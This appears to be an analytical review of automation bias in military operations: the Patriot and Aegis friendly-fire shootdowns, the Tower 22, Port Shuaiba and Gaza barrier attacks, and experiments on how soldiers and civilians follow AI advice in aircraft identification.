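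This conclusion explains a great deal, but it rests on reconstruction. Hawley's team read the boards' reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They could not test how a better-trained crew would have acted in the same ten seconds. Hawley had also warned the army about these dangers in a 1992 paper, so he was not a neutral judge of whether they had come about. Ten seconds may be too short for any crew to catch the error without outside information. Jovchevski and colleagues propose counting an error as automation bias only if operators had a fair chance to catch it. Hawley, too, places most of the responsibility on the designers, trainers and commanders who made decisions years earlier.

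When the army later tested revised Patriot software in an exercise, crews still shot down friendly aircraft far too often, so the new software was not enough. The crews' training had again fallen short, and it is unclear from the test how much of the problem came from poor preparation and how much from the remaining technical faults.

The army's trust in Patriot ended abruptly after the system shot down the F/A-18. The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, stopped them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Patriot might not have fired in time to protect the soldiers who depended on it. According to Hawley, the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it was luck that no more ballistic missiles came.

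### USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data, wrong report

The US Navy's Aegis combat system links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and can fire without a human order. In July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew was under pressure because the ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence pointed to an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before.

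Later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly. Its data matched a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

The displays made this mistake easier. According to the navy's 1988 investigation, the large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, a sailor had to read its altitude on a small numerical display, remember it and compare it with the next reading, during a battle. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding the information to the large screens. The IFF controls could also mislead the crew. An operator had apparently left the equipment querying the area around the airport after the airliner took off, so a reply from a military aircraft there could seem to come from the airliner.

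Poor displays explain how people could misread the data, but not why the errors all pointed towards an attack. That was probably because the crew expected one.

Kahn and colleagues present Vincennes as an example of harm from a bias against automation, the opposite of the Patriot cases. Vincennes does differ from those cases in that the error arose with the crew and not in the equipment. But Kahn and colleagues do not show that anyone saw the correct data and rejected it. A sailor who reports a falling altitude presumably believes that the machine shows one. Telling that sailor to trust Aegis more would have achieved nothing, but an upward arrow on the display to show that the aircraft was climbing might have worked.

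### USS Gettysburg, 2024: a fault that nobody passed on

In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking them with drones and cruise missiles. Early on 22 December local time, two F/A-18F jets approached the carrier to land. Gettysburg's crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles, and the captain decided to fire at both. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile struck. The pilot of the second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

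IFF should have identified the jets, and so should Link 16, a radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities. Both had been failing for weeks. Shukla, drawing on the navy's redacted investigation report, gives an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the week before the shootdown. There were five more in the last five hours, and nobody reported them up the chain of command. Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times, and came back more than two hours before the missiles were fired.

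The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several intermittent IFF failures from the report. Sometimes the screens showed out-of-date IFF signals, sometimes they left out replies in the secure mode that military aircraft use, and sometimes the replies did not match the radar picture that the ships shared. Because such a system works properly much of the time, a sailor who glances at it may see nothing wrong.

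That night, the ship's systems or crew had tagged the jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, and this belief changed what "unknown" meant. In a hypothetical long campaign, 2,000 friendly aircraft and 100 missiles approach a ship, and the missiles never answer an IFF query.

| | IFF misses 1 friendly aircraft in 100 | IFF misses 1 in 2 |
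|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft marked "unknown" | 20 | 1,000 |
| Missiles marked "unknown" | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that an "unknown" is a missile | 83% | 9% |

A captain who thinks the ship is in the situation described in the first column has good reason to fear an unknown contact. In the second, ten out of eleven unknown contacts are friendly, but the screen can look the same in both situations.

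Air Force Times reports that the crew also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, which gave them no reason to think the contacts were friendly. But according to Shukla's timeline, two fighter patrols, several tankers and a radar aircraft were still in the air.

Unlike the Patriot crew, Gettysburg's crew had some time. In Shukla's timeline, the first shot came a minute or two after the tracks were detected. The investigators concluded that people across the group of ships had enough time and information to prevent the mistake. On the carrier, the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that Gettysburg had reported as a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer overseeing the battle from the carrier did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the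 second shot, though that may be a lot to expect, since it came only about 40 seconds after the first.

### Equipment, training, the shift change and the interface

The faulty equipment was probably necessary for the mistake, since a working IFF would have marked the jets as friendly. But the faults alone do not explain why this crew fired. At eleven faults a day, the ship had been through more than 70 in a week without shooting anyone down, and a navy officer told The War Zone that the underlying IFF software problem was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. The navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

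The shift change helps to explain how a known fault led to a false belief. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch took over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning, and that its members did not know about the IFF malfunction. The outgoing watch may have known about it but did not pass this on. The handover was not mainly to blame, however, because sailors had already failed to report the faults to their superiors over several hours, and the investigators held that the captain could have understood the state of the equipment and the weaknesses of the crew.

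The navy's official explanation, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone is making a mistake. The details support this. Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to Shukla, members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from Gettysburg's air-defence staff at the planning brief, and the ship's crew had only a few printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters. A crew that does not know the flying plan can easily believe that all aircraft have landed, and has less information with which to question a wrong label.

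There is less direct evidence about the interface. In early 2025, months before the navy released its findings, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave an account based on unnamed sources in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. According to Eyer, one operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet. The ship then shut down part of its radar so that a helicopter could land, and when the jet reappeared on the screens, someone labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the software.

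The War Zone confirms the helicopter and the reduced radar coverage, and the navy has confirmed that Aegis had IFF software faults, but the stuck message is unconfirmed. If the message did get stuck, the operator believed the warning had gone out while the captain believed that nobody objected, a misunderstanding that a spoken warning would have avoided.

Even without Eyer's account, the shift change points to a weakness in the interface. An incoming watch can be unaware of a fault only if the screens do not make it obvious. If a warning beside the word "unknown" had shown how often IFF had failed in the last few hours, the new watch would have depended much less on what the old one remembered to mention. Such a warning was probably the easiest way to break the chain of errors, although better joint training would have protected against more kinds of mistake.

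Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people at several levels for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They still placed the heaviest blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". These findings can both be right, because over-reliance explains why the contacts looked hostile, while the captain's responsibility depends on what he could have checked.

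### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Some recent losses look similar but provide little evidence about automation so far. In March 2026, the United States lost three F-15E jets to friendly fire over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats the losses as a warning about AI, but leaves open whether a Kuwaiti F/A-18 or a Patriot battery fired. Other reports attribute the losses to the Kuwaiti fighter, which had a pilot. A display can also give a pilot wrong information, but unless an investigation finds that this happened, the case is not evidence that anyone trusted an automated system too much.

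### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

In November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg shootdown, Kahn and colleagues compared Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation's rules and training shape how much people rely on a machine. The comparison works well because the two systems offer almost the same choices.

| What the crew leaves to the machine | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: people label each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
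| Labelling tracks | Automatic identification | IFF and identification "doctrines", which are rules the crew switches on |
| Labelling tracks and picking out threats, while a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
| Firing as well, unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

By one account, the army relied more on automation than the navy did. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training rewarded speed, and success in 1991 gave crews confidence. The navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The navy also warned in a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

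The Gettysburg case weakens the idea that navy practice makes crews sceptical of the machine. The ship's log recorded repeated IFF faults, yet the crew acted as if IFF worked. The 1991 manual suggests one way this can happen. Under its instructions, sailors were to send aircraft to look at a contact that gave no IFF reply, but to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short. Eyer describes a similar rule in force on the night of the shootdown, when ships under attack had to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. Such a rule requires sailors to act as though IFF works, so when it fails they treat friendly aircraft as targets, even if they know in principle that the equipment can fail.

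The contrast is more accurate as a description of who decides to fire. Shukla names three people, including the captain, who dealt with the tracks on Gettysburg, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Aegis fired by itself. But in the F/A-18 case of 2003, a launcher fired when nobody had meant it to. Keeping the decision with people prevents that kind of accident, but it does much less to prevent a mistaken shot when everyone making the decision is using the same faulty picture.

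The navy also had a rule between commanders that resembled Patriot's automatic mode. Under *command by negation*, a subordinate commander acts on his or her own judgement unless a superior intervenes. Shukla argues that this suits a situation in which everyone can see clearly and all systems work, and that the known faults called for tighter control. The five minutes without a cease-fire order support this argument, because the people who could have stopped Gettysburg were unsure what was happening, and the rule allowed the ship to keep firing unless they intervened.

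Four shootdowns over 36 years are too few to show which service has the safer approach, and the two systems also faced different threats. Patriot crews faced ballistic missiles, which leave almost no time for discussion, and Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, credit Patriot's automatic mode with successful defences in both wars against Iraq. Kahn and colleagues themselves conclude that either approach can end in disaster, and the Gettysburg case supports this.

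After 2003, two people in a van could no longer keep up with the airspace around them, so the army borrowed an idea from the navy. It tried out a fire coordination centre for Patriot battalions, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. Hawley saw this as a promising step. But Gettysburg had a combat information centre with a full watch on duty, and the investigators found that the team could not help the captain regain his grasp of the situation. A larger crew is more likely to catch a wrong label only if some members have information that the others lack and share it aloud.

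## What happened when bases and borders relied on sensors and alarms?

Attacks caught people unprepared along Israel's border with Gaza in 2023, at an American outpost in Jordan in 2024 and at an American operations centre in Kuwait in 2026, whereas the air-defence crews had fired when they should have waited.

A successful attack shows over-confidence only if someone would have acted differently had they known what the equipment could do. Commanders may also leave a position thinly defended because they think an attack unlikely, have nothing more to send or are following an order.

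### Operators and commanders

An over-confident operator takes a blank screen as proof that nothing is coming, or doesn't look again at a faint contact. The mistake lasts for seconds or minutes. An over-confident commander or planner treats the equipment as protection and removes guards, leaves roofs unprotected or keeps no reserve. These decisions may come months before an attack and can expose thousands of people who never use the equipment.

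Either operators or headquarters can be over-confident when the other is not. Operators often know the equipment's weaknesses better because they see it fail, but their warnings may not reach or persuade headquarters. In that case, better displays and training for operators will do little good.

Commanders also leave more evidence of what they believed, in troop numbers, contingency plans and answers to requests. Because operators leave hardly any, investigators mostly have to rely on what operators say afterwards, when they know the consequences of the mistake.

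### Tower 22: four minutes from radar to impact

Tower 22 is a small American outpost in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. On 28 January 2024, Iranian-backed militants hit its living quarters with a drone, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The Washington Post obtained the army's investigation report, and Stars and Stripes (2025) carried the newspaper's account. The army withheld more than half of the report's 4,500 pages, so the account is incomplete.

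Just after 4 a.m., the night crew in the operations centre learnt that a militia channel on Telegram had posted about plans for a drone attack. The outpost's second-in-command told them to "stay vigilant". At 5:30, they were watching an American drone return from a surveillance flight. A minute later, the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew kept watching the friendly drone as it came in to land, with a powerful surveillance camera trained on it. At 5:35, there was a whirring like a lawnmower's, then an explosion. Nobody had ordered the base's 350 troops, most of them asleep, to take cover.

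The radar had detected the object, but the radars at Tower 22 did not classify contacts as drones, so the crew had to work out what each one was. They told investigators that they never saw the attack drone on their screens, but described two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. If one of those was the drone, they saw it and misjudged it. Dismissing a drone as too far away is risky, since one flying at 180 kilometres per hour covers 12 kilometres in four minutes.

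The radar supplied no label, so the crew were not following a wrong one. A radar that could recognise drones would probably have helped, but it could also have marked the attack drone as a bird and given the crew more reason to ignore it.

Crew members said that watching the friendly drone land may have distracted them. The militants may also have timed their attack to coincide with the landing. A crew following an aircraft they expect could easily overlook something more important, as in the cueing experiments.

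Investigators put much of the blame on how the outpost ran its night shift. An enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer, although an attack was most likely at night. Crew members were unsure of their roles and "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The battle drills were inadequate, and the crew were exhausted from 12-hour shifts. The army later cut the night shift to eight hours, assigned more leaders to the base and added training.

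Missing equipment also left Tower 22 less protected. Four months before the attack, US Army Central, the headquarters for army operations in the Middle East, refused it an air-defence system that could shoot down drones. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. Army Central also refused a radar better at detecting drones. Tower 22 was left with only electronic warfare systems, which try to disable a drone or throw it off course.

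The refused radar would probably have been more useful than the interceptor that morning, because the crew did not recognise the target and an interceptor doesn't help until someone does. The existing radar's limits also affected how readily the crew could raise an alarm. If a radar shows 20 unidentified contacts a night, a crew can't wake the whole base for each of them. Still, after a specific warning, an unknown object heading for the base was worth the risk of a false alarm, which would have meant some lost sleep for 350 people.

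Little evidence suggests that anyone at Tower 22 overrated its equipment. Troops had struggled for weeks to detect or disable small reconnaissance drones near the base, and soldiers there later described growing unease. Nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that the crew expected its jammers to handle whatever arrived, a belief that would have given them less reason to examine a faint contact.

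The newspaper lists "complacency" among the failures, apparently meaning complacency about the enemy. Investigators criticised the outpost's leaders for not appreciating how likely an attack was. Their superiors had made a similar mistake when they judged Tower 22 to be at lower risk than other bases. Underestimating the enemy and overestimating the defences may both keep soldiers from watching for attacks, but a better understanding of the radar would have corrected only the second error.

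### Port Shuaiba: safe from which threat?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders had already spread out their forces in the region to make them harder to hit. Several dozen members of the 103rd Sustainment Command, an army reserve unit that manages supplies, had moved from Camp Arifjan, a large base in Kuwait, to an operations centre in the working port of Shuaiba. On 1 March, an Iranian drone came through the centre's tin roof and killed six of them.

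In CBS News' *Army survivors of deadly attack in Kuwait dispute Pentagon's account*, survivors said missile alarms had sent about 60 troops into a concrete bunker while a ballistic missile flew over. An all-clear came at about 9:15 a.m. Officers took off their helmets and went back to their desks, and the drone struck about 30 minutes later.

The army's report gives slightly different times, according to the Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). It says that soldiers sheltered from 7 a.m., the port's loudspeaker announced an all-clear at about 9:38, and the drone struck about 20 minutes later. It also says that radar did not detect the drone and that no alarm sounded. On either timeline, the soldiers were back at work and did not know an attack was coming.

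#### The Pentagon's account and the survivors'

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the drone a "squirter" that had slipped through the defences of a fortified site. The Pentagon's spokesman pointed to the site's six-foot walls and "the most extensive Air Defense umbrella in the world", according to IBTimes UK's *US Officials Question 'Makeshift' Facility in Kuwait After Troop Deaths*. Survivors told CBS News that the walls were concrete barriers against mortar and rocket blasts, and that there was no cover overhead. One said the site's capability against drones was "none".

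The two sides also disagree about whether the unit asked for more. In July, Hegseth told a senator that nobody had refused a single drone or defence request "at any level", according to a letter from Senator Baldwin's office (2026). Sworn statements in the army's report contradict this. ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026) reports that several soldiers described failed attempts to get a counter-drone system. The army reportedly said the system was "not a priority" for the port. Another soldier said the army turned down a request for overhead cover because a different location needed the materials more.

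The survivors are more convincing about what stood at the port, because several of them gave matching statements under oath and are unlikely to have misremembered a tin roof. A US official also gave them some support, telling The Intercept (2026) that Hegseth's assurances about protecting troops "obviously were not true" and attributing earlier casualties to a lack of overhead protection, citing Port Shuaiba as the example.

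The army's report maintains that all American installations in Kuwait had "layered defense capabilities" against missiles and drones. That could be true of the country as a whole, but the Associated Press has reported that the only American air defence covering the port was a Patriot system more than ten miles away that was poorly suited to shooting down Iranian drones.

Layers of defence also protect people less than they seem to when they all depend on the same sensors. In a hypothetical example, three layers each stop 80 per cent of the drones that a shared radar detects. If the radar detects every drone, fewer than 1 in 100 get through. If it misses one drone in ten, about 11 in 100 get through, and a fourth layer using the same radar would hardly change that.

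#### What the investigation left out

The investigation assigned no blame and recommended no discipline. An official told ABC News that it was meant to establish the facts of the attack, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of inquiry (*Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, 2026). The same official identified the weapon as a jet-powered Shahed.

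Critics also doubt the army's independence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers will investigate Iranian attack that killed 6 U.S. troops* (2026) reports that the army first assigned the investigation to a mid-ranking officer in the affected unit, and later to a more senior one at its parent command. The resulting report has more than 50 completely blank pages and little analysis of what to improve. The lack of information in it about what commanders believed is therefore not evidence that they judged the defences correctly.

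#### Why this is mainly a case of missing defences

The unit seems to have understood quite well the danger it was in. According to the letter from Senator Baldwin's office, the unit had assessed the port before the move and judged it unsuitable because it lacked the necessary defences, and the unit's leaders knew of intelligence that Iran would probably strike there. The evening before the attack, soldiers saw small drones hovering over the port and ran for the bunkers. "We had no means to counter them either," one of the soldiers told investigators.

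Officers told the Associated Press that the two generals responsible for the move also knew that the port had no defences against drones, and that they were following orders. If so, the generals either accepted a known risk or had no choice, which may deserve criticism but is not over-confidence in a machine. The senator's letter also cites reporting that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had too few counter-drone systems to send one.

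However, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, says in CBS News' *Troops say Army ignored request for more medical support before deadly attack* that when soldiers began asking for more drone defence, "We were told: Don't worry about protection." Whoever told them this may have believed that the regional air defences covered the port, which would be a commander's over-confidence, or may only have meant that protection was somebody else's job. The Pentagon's later talk of an "umbrella" doesn't settle which, because a spokesman's defence of the department after a disaster isn't good evidence of what planners thought beforehand.

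#### What the all-clear adds

A drone could kill people at those desks because the defences were missing, and the all-clear helps to explain why they were sitting there at that moment without helmets. It followed a missile alarm, and the missile had gone. But people who hear "all clear" will naturally assume it covers drones too, and sensors that miss drones can't be used to rule them out.

It isn't certain that anyone trusted the sensors too much. In the interviews behind MPR News' *Soldiers and Gold Star families press Army leadership* (2026), some soldiers said that higher-ranking officers had pushed for the all-clear, but it is unclear who decided. Those officers may have believed the sky was empty, or wanted the supply work to restart after more than two hours. The soldiers who went back to their desks were obeying an announcement they had no means of checking, so it would be unfair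 to call their mistake automation bias.

In a letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) asked whether the port's warning system had known problems. An all-clear based on equipment that someone knew to be faulty would be a clear case of over-reliance, but the letter contains no evidence that this happened.

An announcement that named the threat, such as "missile alert over, drone threat continues", would have been more accurate. Commanders could then have had people keep their helmets on and brought back only the staff they needed. With half the people at their desks, a drone would have hit about half as many on average. But nobody can run a supply operation from a bunker for a whole war, and a stronger roof would have protected people even if the announcement was wrong.

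### The Gaza barrier: cameras in place of soldiers

Israel completed a new barrier around the Gaza Strip in December 2021 at a cost of 3.5 billion shekels. Most of the money went on an underground section to stop Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, from tunnelling into Israel. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* describes the section above ground as a fence with sensors, cameras and guns that operators fired remotely. Patrols drove along it, but few soldiers were stationed there.

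On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones sold online to disable the cameras and the guns. Three observation balloons meant to provide a second line of surveillance had stopped working weeks earlier, and the military had put off repairs until after the holidays. Equipment for jamming hostile drones also failed, for reasons still unknown when Globes reported on it a month later. The attackers quickly reached the military bases near the border and disabled their communications, which made it harder to call for help. About 5,000 people crossed the border and killed more than 1,160 that day.

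Much of this defence could fail at once. Even an undamaged remote-controlled gun is useless without a camera feed, and the cameras and guns stood in plain view. Eviatar Matania, the founding head of Israel's cyber directorate, told Globes that such systems always need backups so that no single failure can disable everything. Soldiers on the ground would have been one backup, since they can see and shoot without a data link.

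#### What the Israeli military found

Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* describes the investigations that the Israeli military released about its own failures. They found that the border defences had created a false sense of security, and that the military stationed fewer troops along the barrier because it was confident in it.

The worst case that Southern Command had considered was about 70 attackers crossing at two places, but the actual force was roughly 70 times as large. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, told Globes that the idea behind the fence came from an incident in which Hezbollah fighters climbed a fence with a ladder. Nobody had imagined attackers flying over it or breaking through with heavy machinery.

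The barrier may have worked well against tunnels, since the military's investigators found that it forced Hamas to look for other ways in. But success underground was not evidence of how well the fence would hold up above ground.

It was senior officers, rather than the operators, who were over-confident before the 7 October attack. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, describe the young women conscripts who watched the camera feeds. Months before the attack, while the cameras were still working, one of them wrote three reports about extensive and unusual training close to the barrier. Others noted that Hamas was practising attacks on border posts and on mock-ups of tanks. The conscripts had understood what they saw, but senior officers dismissed their warnings, explaining the training as a way to maintain fighters' skills and morale.

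The military's conclusions are hard to reconcile with this. Zitun quotes one investigation as finding that nobody had detected any sign of the attack, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". Yet the same set of investigations identified at least ten warning signs over two years. Perhaps the investigators meant that nobody had predicted this particular attack on this particular day. Otherwise, the statement is unfair to the conscripts.

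#### Was the technology to blame?

Rimer, in *October 7 failure*, argues that the fault lay with commanders who misused good equipment because they believed that Hamas was deterred and cared more about Gaza's economy than about fighting. Jones and Pinfold also mainly blame assumptions about Hamas. They describe intelligence agencies that deferred to mistaken ideas and priorities set by the prime minister's office, though they also criticise over-reliance on technical intelligence. Israeli officials had a copy of Hamas's attack plan almost a year before the attack but dismissed it as an aspiration.

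This reply has considerable merit. Planning for 70 attackers makes sense if one believes that Hamas doesn't want a war, and someone with that belief might also post few soldiers behind an ordinary fence. Globes reports that Israel first cut the number of soldiers posted to border communities right after the 2014 Gaza war, years before it finished the barrier, so confidence in the completed barrier can't explain all of the cuts.

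But Rimer also lists, among the leaders' mistaken beliefs, the idea that Hamas could not breach the fence, which is a belief about technology. Over-confidence in technology is always a human error, so showing that humans were at fault doesn't rule it out. The belief in the fence and the belief that Hamas was deterred also reinforced each other. A deterred enemy would attempt only small raids, the barrier could stop small raids, and every quiet month seemed to confirm both beliefs.

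The mistaken view of Hamas was probably a larger cause than confidence in the fence. Commanders who took the attack plan seriously would presumably have sent more troops even if they thought highly of the fence, while commanders who doubted the fence but still thought Hamas was deterred might well have sent no extra troops. The barrier made it feel safe to assume Hamas was deterred, because the wall would still be there if that assumption was wrong.

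Some Israeli officers had seen the danger. In 2018, Brigadier General Eran Ortal wrote that it would be wrong to assume the barrier would prove "more immune than its predecessors". He also thought that the barrier and Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, had made it easier for governments to hold back from confronting Hamas, which used the time to grow stronger. If he is right, a defence can work as designed and still increase the threat it will later face. His claim is hard to test because governments had other reasons for restraint.

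#### Cheap precautions against unlikely attacks

Giora Eiland, a retired general who in the months before October 2023 lectured officers on the surprise attack of 1973, told Globes that commanders focus too much on how likely an attack is and should also ask how bad it would be and how easily they could prepare. On a night with some odd signals and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of an attack, a commander could wake the troops at 4 a.m., put them in position and keep a drone in the air for a few hours, all without calling up reserves. If being caught asleep is 1,000 times as bad as a broken night, waking the troops is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.1 per cent.

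The argument also applies to Tower 22, where an order to take cover would have taken little effort. Such precautions are harder to sustain if odd signals turn up every few nights, because troops get tired and the enemy can stage exercises until everyone is used to them. Zitun reports that an Israeli general warned in 2022 that Hamas might disguise an attack as a drill. According to the journalist Ronen Bergman, the same general made that mistake at 3 a.m. on 7 October.

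### Comparing the evidence

The strength ratings below depend on whether evidence shows that someone gave up other protection because they trusted the system. Gaza is rated high because the military itself concluded that this happened.

| Case | What people expected | What the system could do | Who held the false belief | Evidence of over-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower 22 | The crew thought the contacts they noticed were birds or too distant to matter. Senior commanders thought an attack less likely than elsewhere. | The radar detected objects but did not classify them as drones. Electronic warfare could disrupt some drones, but nothing on the base could shoot one down. | Operators misjudged the contact, and commanders misjudged the threat. Neither clearly overrated the equipment. | Weak |
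| Port Shuaiba | After the all-clear, soldiers expected to be able to work without protective gear. | Alarms warned of missiles. Radar missed the drone, and the unit had nothing at the port to stop it. | Possibly whoever ordered the all-clear. Many soldiers, and reportedly their generals, knew that the port lacked drone defences. | Weak for the choice of site, slightly stronger for the all-clear |
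| Gaza barrier | Planners expected to contain a raid by about 70 people. | The barrier obstructed tunnels. Above ground, it depended on exposed cameras and remote-controlled guns. | Commanders and planners. The operators watching the cameras had raised warnings. | Strong that it existed and reduced troop numbers, moderate that it was a main cause of the disaster |

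## Do military personnel trust AI advice too much or too little?

Investigators of a shootdown or surprise attack have to reconstruct what people believed about their equipment, whereas experimenters can set the equipment's accuracy and watch how people use it. Most laboratory studies of automation bias tested students, pilots or medical staff. Several recent experiments have tested soldiers and officers, and their results seem to conflict. American cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians did. Israeli personnel approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers than when it came from an AI system. Australian trainee officers showed no measurable response to AI labels.

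### A little knowledge of AI

The American research began with civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learnt to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The algorithm or analyst was described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

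They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overestimate their understanding of it, and people who knew a lot to recognise its limits. The results fit this. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

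These percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure how persuadable people were, not how biased they were. Someone who changes fewer answers may have stopped following bad advice or good advice. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the changes that made an answer better or worse were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowing about AI seems to have helped these people judge when to follow the advice. But three-quarters of all participants scored below about a third of the maximum on the AI background scale, so the figures for people with the most background come from relatively few participants.

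Less skilled participants were also more likely to change their answer after AI advice. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong did so over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had identified them all correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn thought civilians were a fair substitute for military personnel because they saw no reason the two groups would approach such a task differently. The next study gave them reason to doubt this.

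### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They looked for errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

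When the AI gave wrong advice, which it did in about half of the rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. Without the adjustments, the rates are similar, at about 7.8 per cent for cadets (20 of about 258 rounds) and 18 per cent for civilians (143 of about 796). The rates across all rounds are lower, at 3.9 per cent for cadets (20 of 516) and 9.0 per cent for civilians (143 of 1,592), because they include rounds in which the AI was right.

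The gap between cadets and civilians is too large to attribute to chance, because the model's 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians). The cause of the gap is much less clear.

The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI chatbots became common in between. The researchers argue that the aircraft task has not changed and that most people still know little about AI, but the second point is not very convincing for university-educated people in their early twenties. However, AI background did not predict errors in the researchers' statistical model, so the three-year gap may matter less than it appears to. The same result weakens one of their suggested explanations, which is that West Point teaches cadets about AI.

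The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who can tell the aircraft apart need less advice. The model adjusts for skill, but five practice rounds measure it only roughly. On the other hand, wrong advice can only do damage when the first answer was right, and the cadets changed fewer right answers to wrong ones even though they probably had more right answers to begin with.

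Motivation may also have contributed. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and future army officers may take aircraft identification more seriously than members of the public filling in a survey. The study is good evidence that these cadets resisted wrong advice better than these civilians, but it can't separate the effects of training, skill and effort.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Neither the description nor the type of adviser made a significant difference among the civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory, thorough testing is a good reason to trust a system. In the experiment, though, the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the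 others, so the cadets were responding to the description rather than to performance.

Both groups also had to answer before they saw any advice, which tends to reduce over-reliance. A vehicle crew usually sees the label on the tablet first, so its error rate could well be higher than the cadets'. The experiment could not measure omission errors. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so nobody could skip a check because the system gave no alert.

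### Did the cadets reject good advice?

In the same study, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The way they scored the answers probably accounts for most of this difference, which would otherwise suggest that algorithm aversion is the bigger problem.

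Participants counted as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, and kept that answer after the AI agreed, would therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

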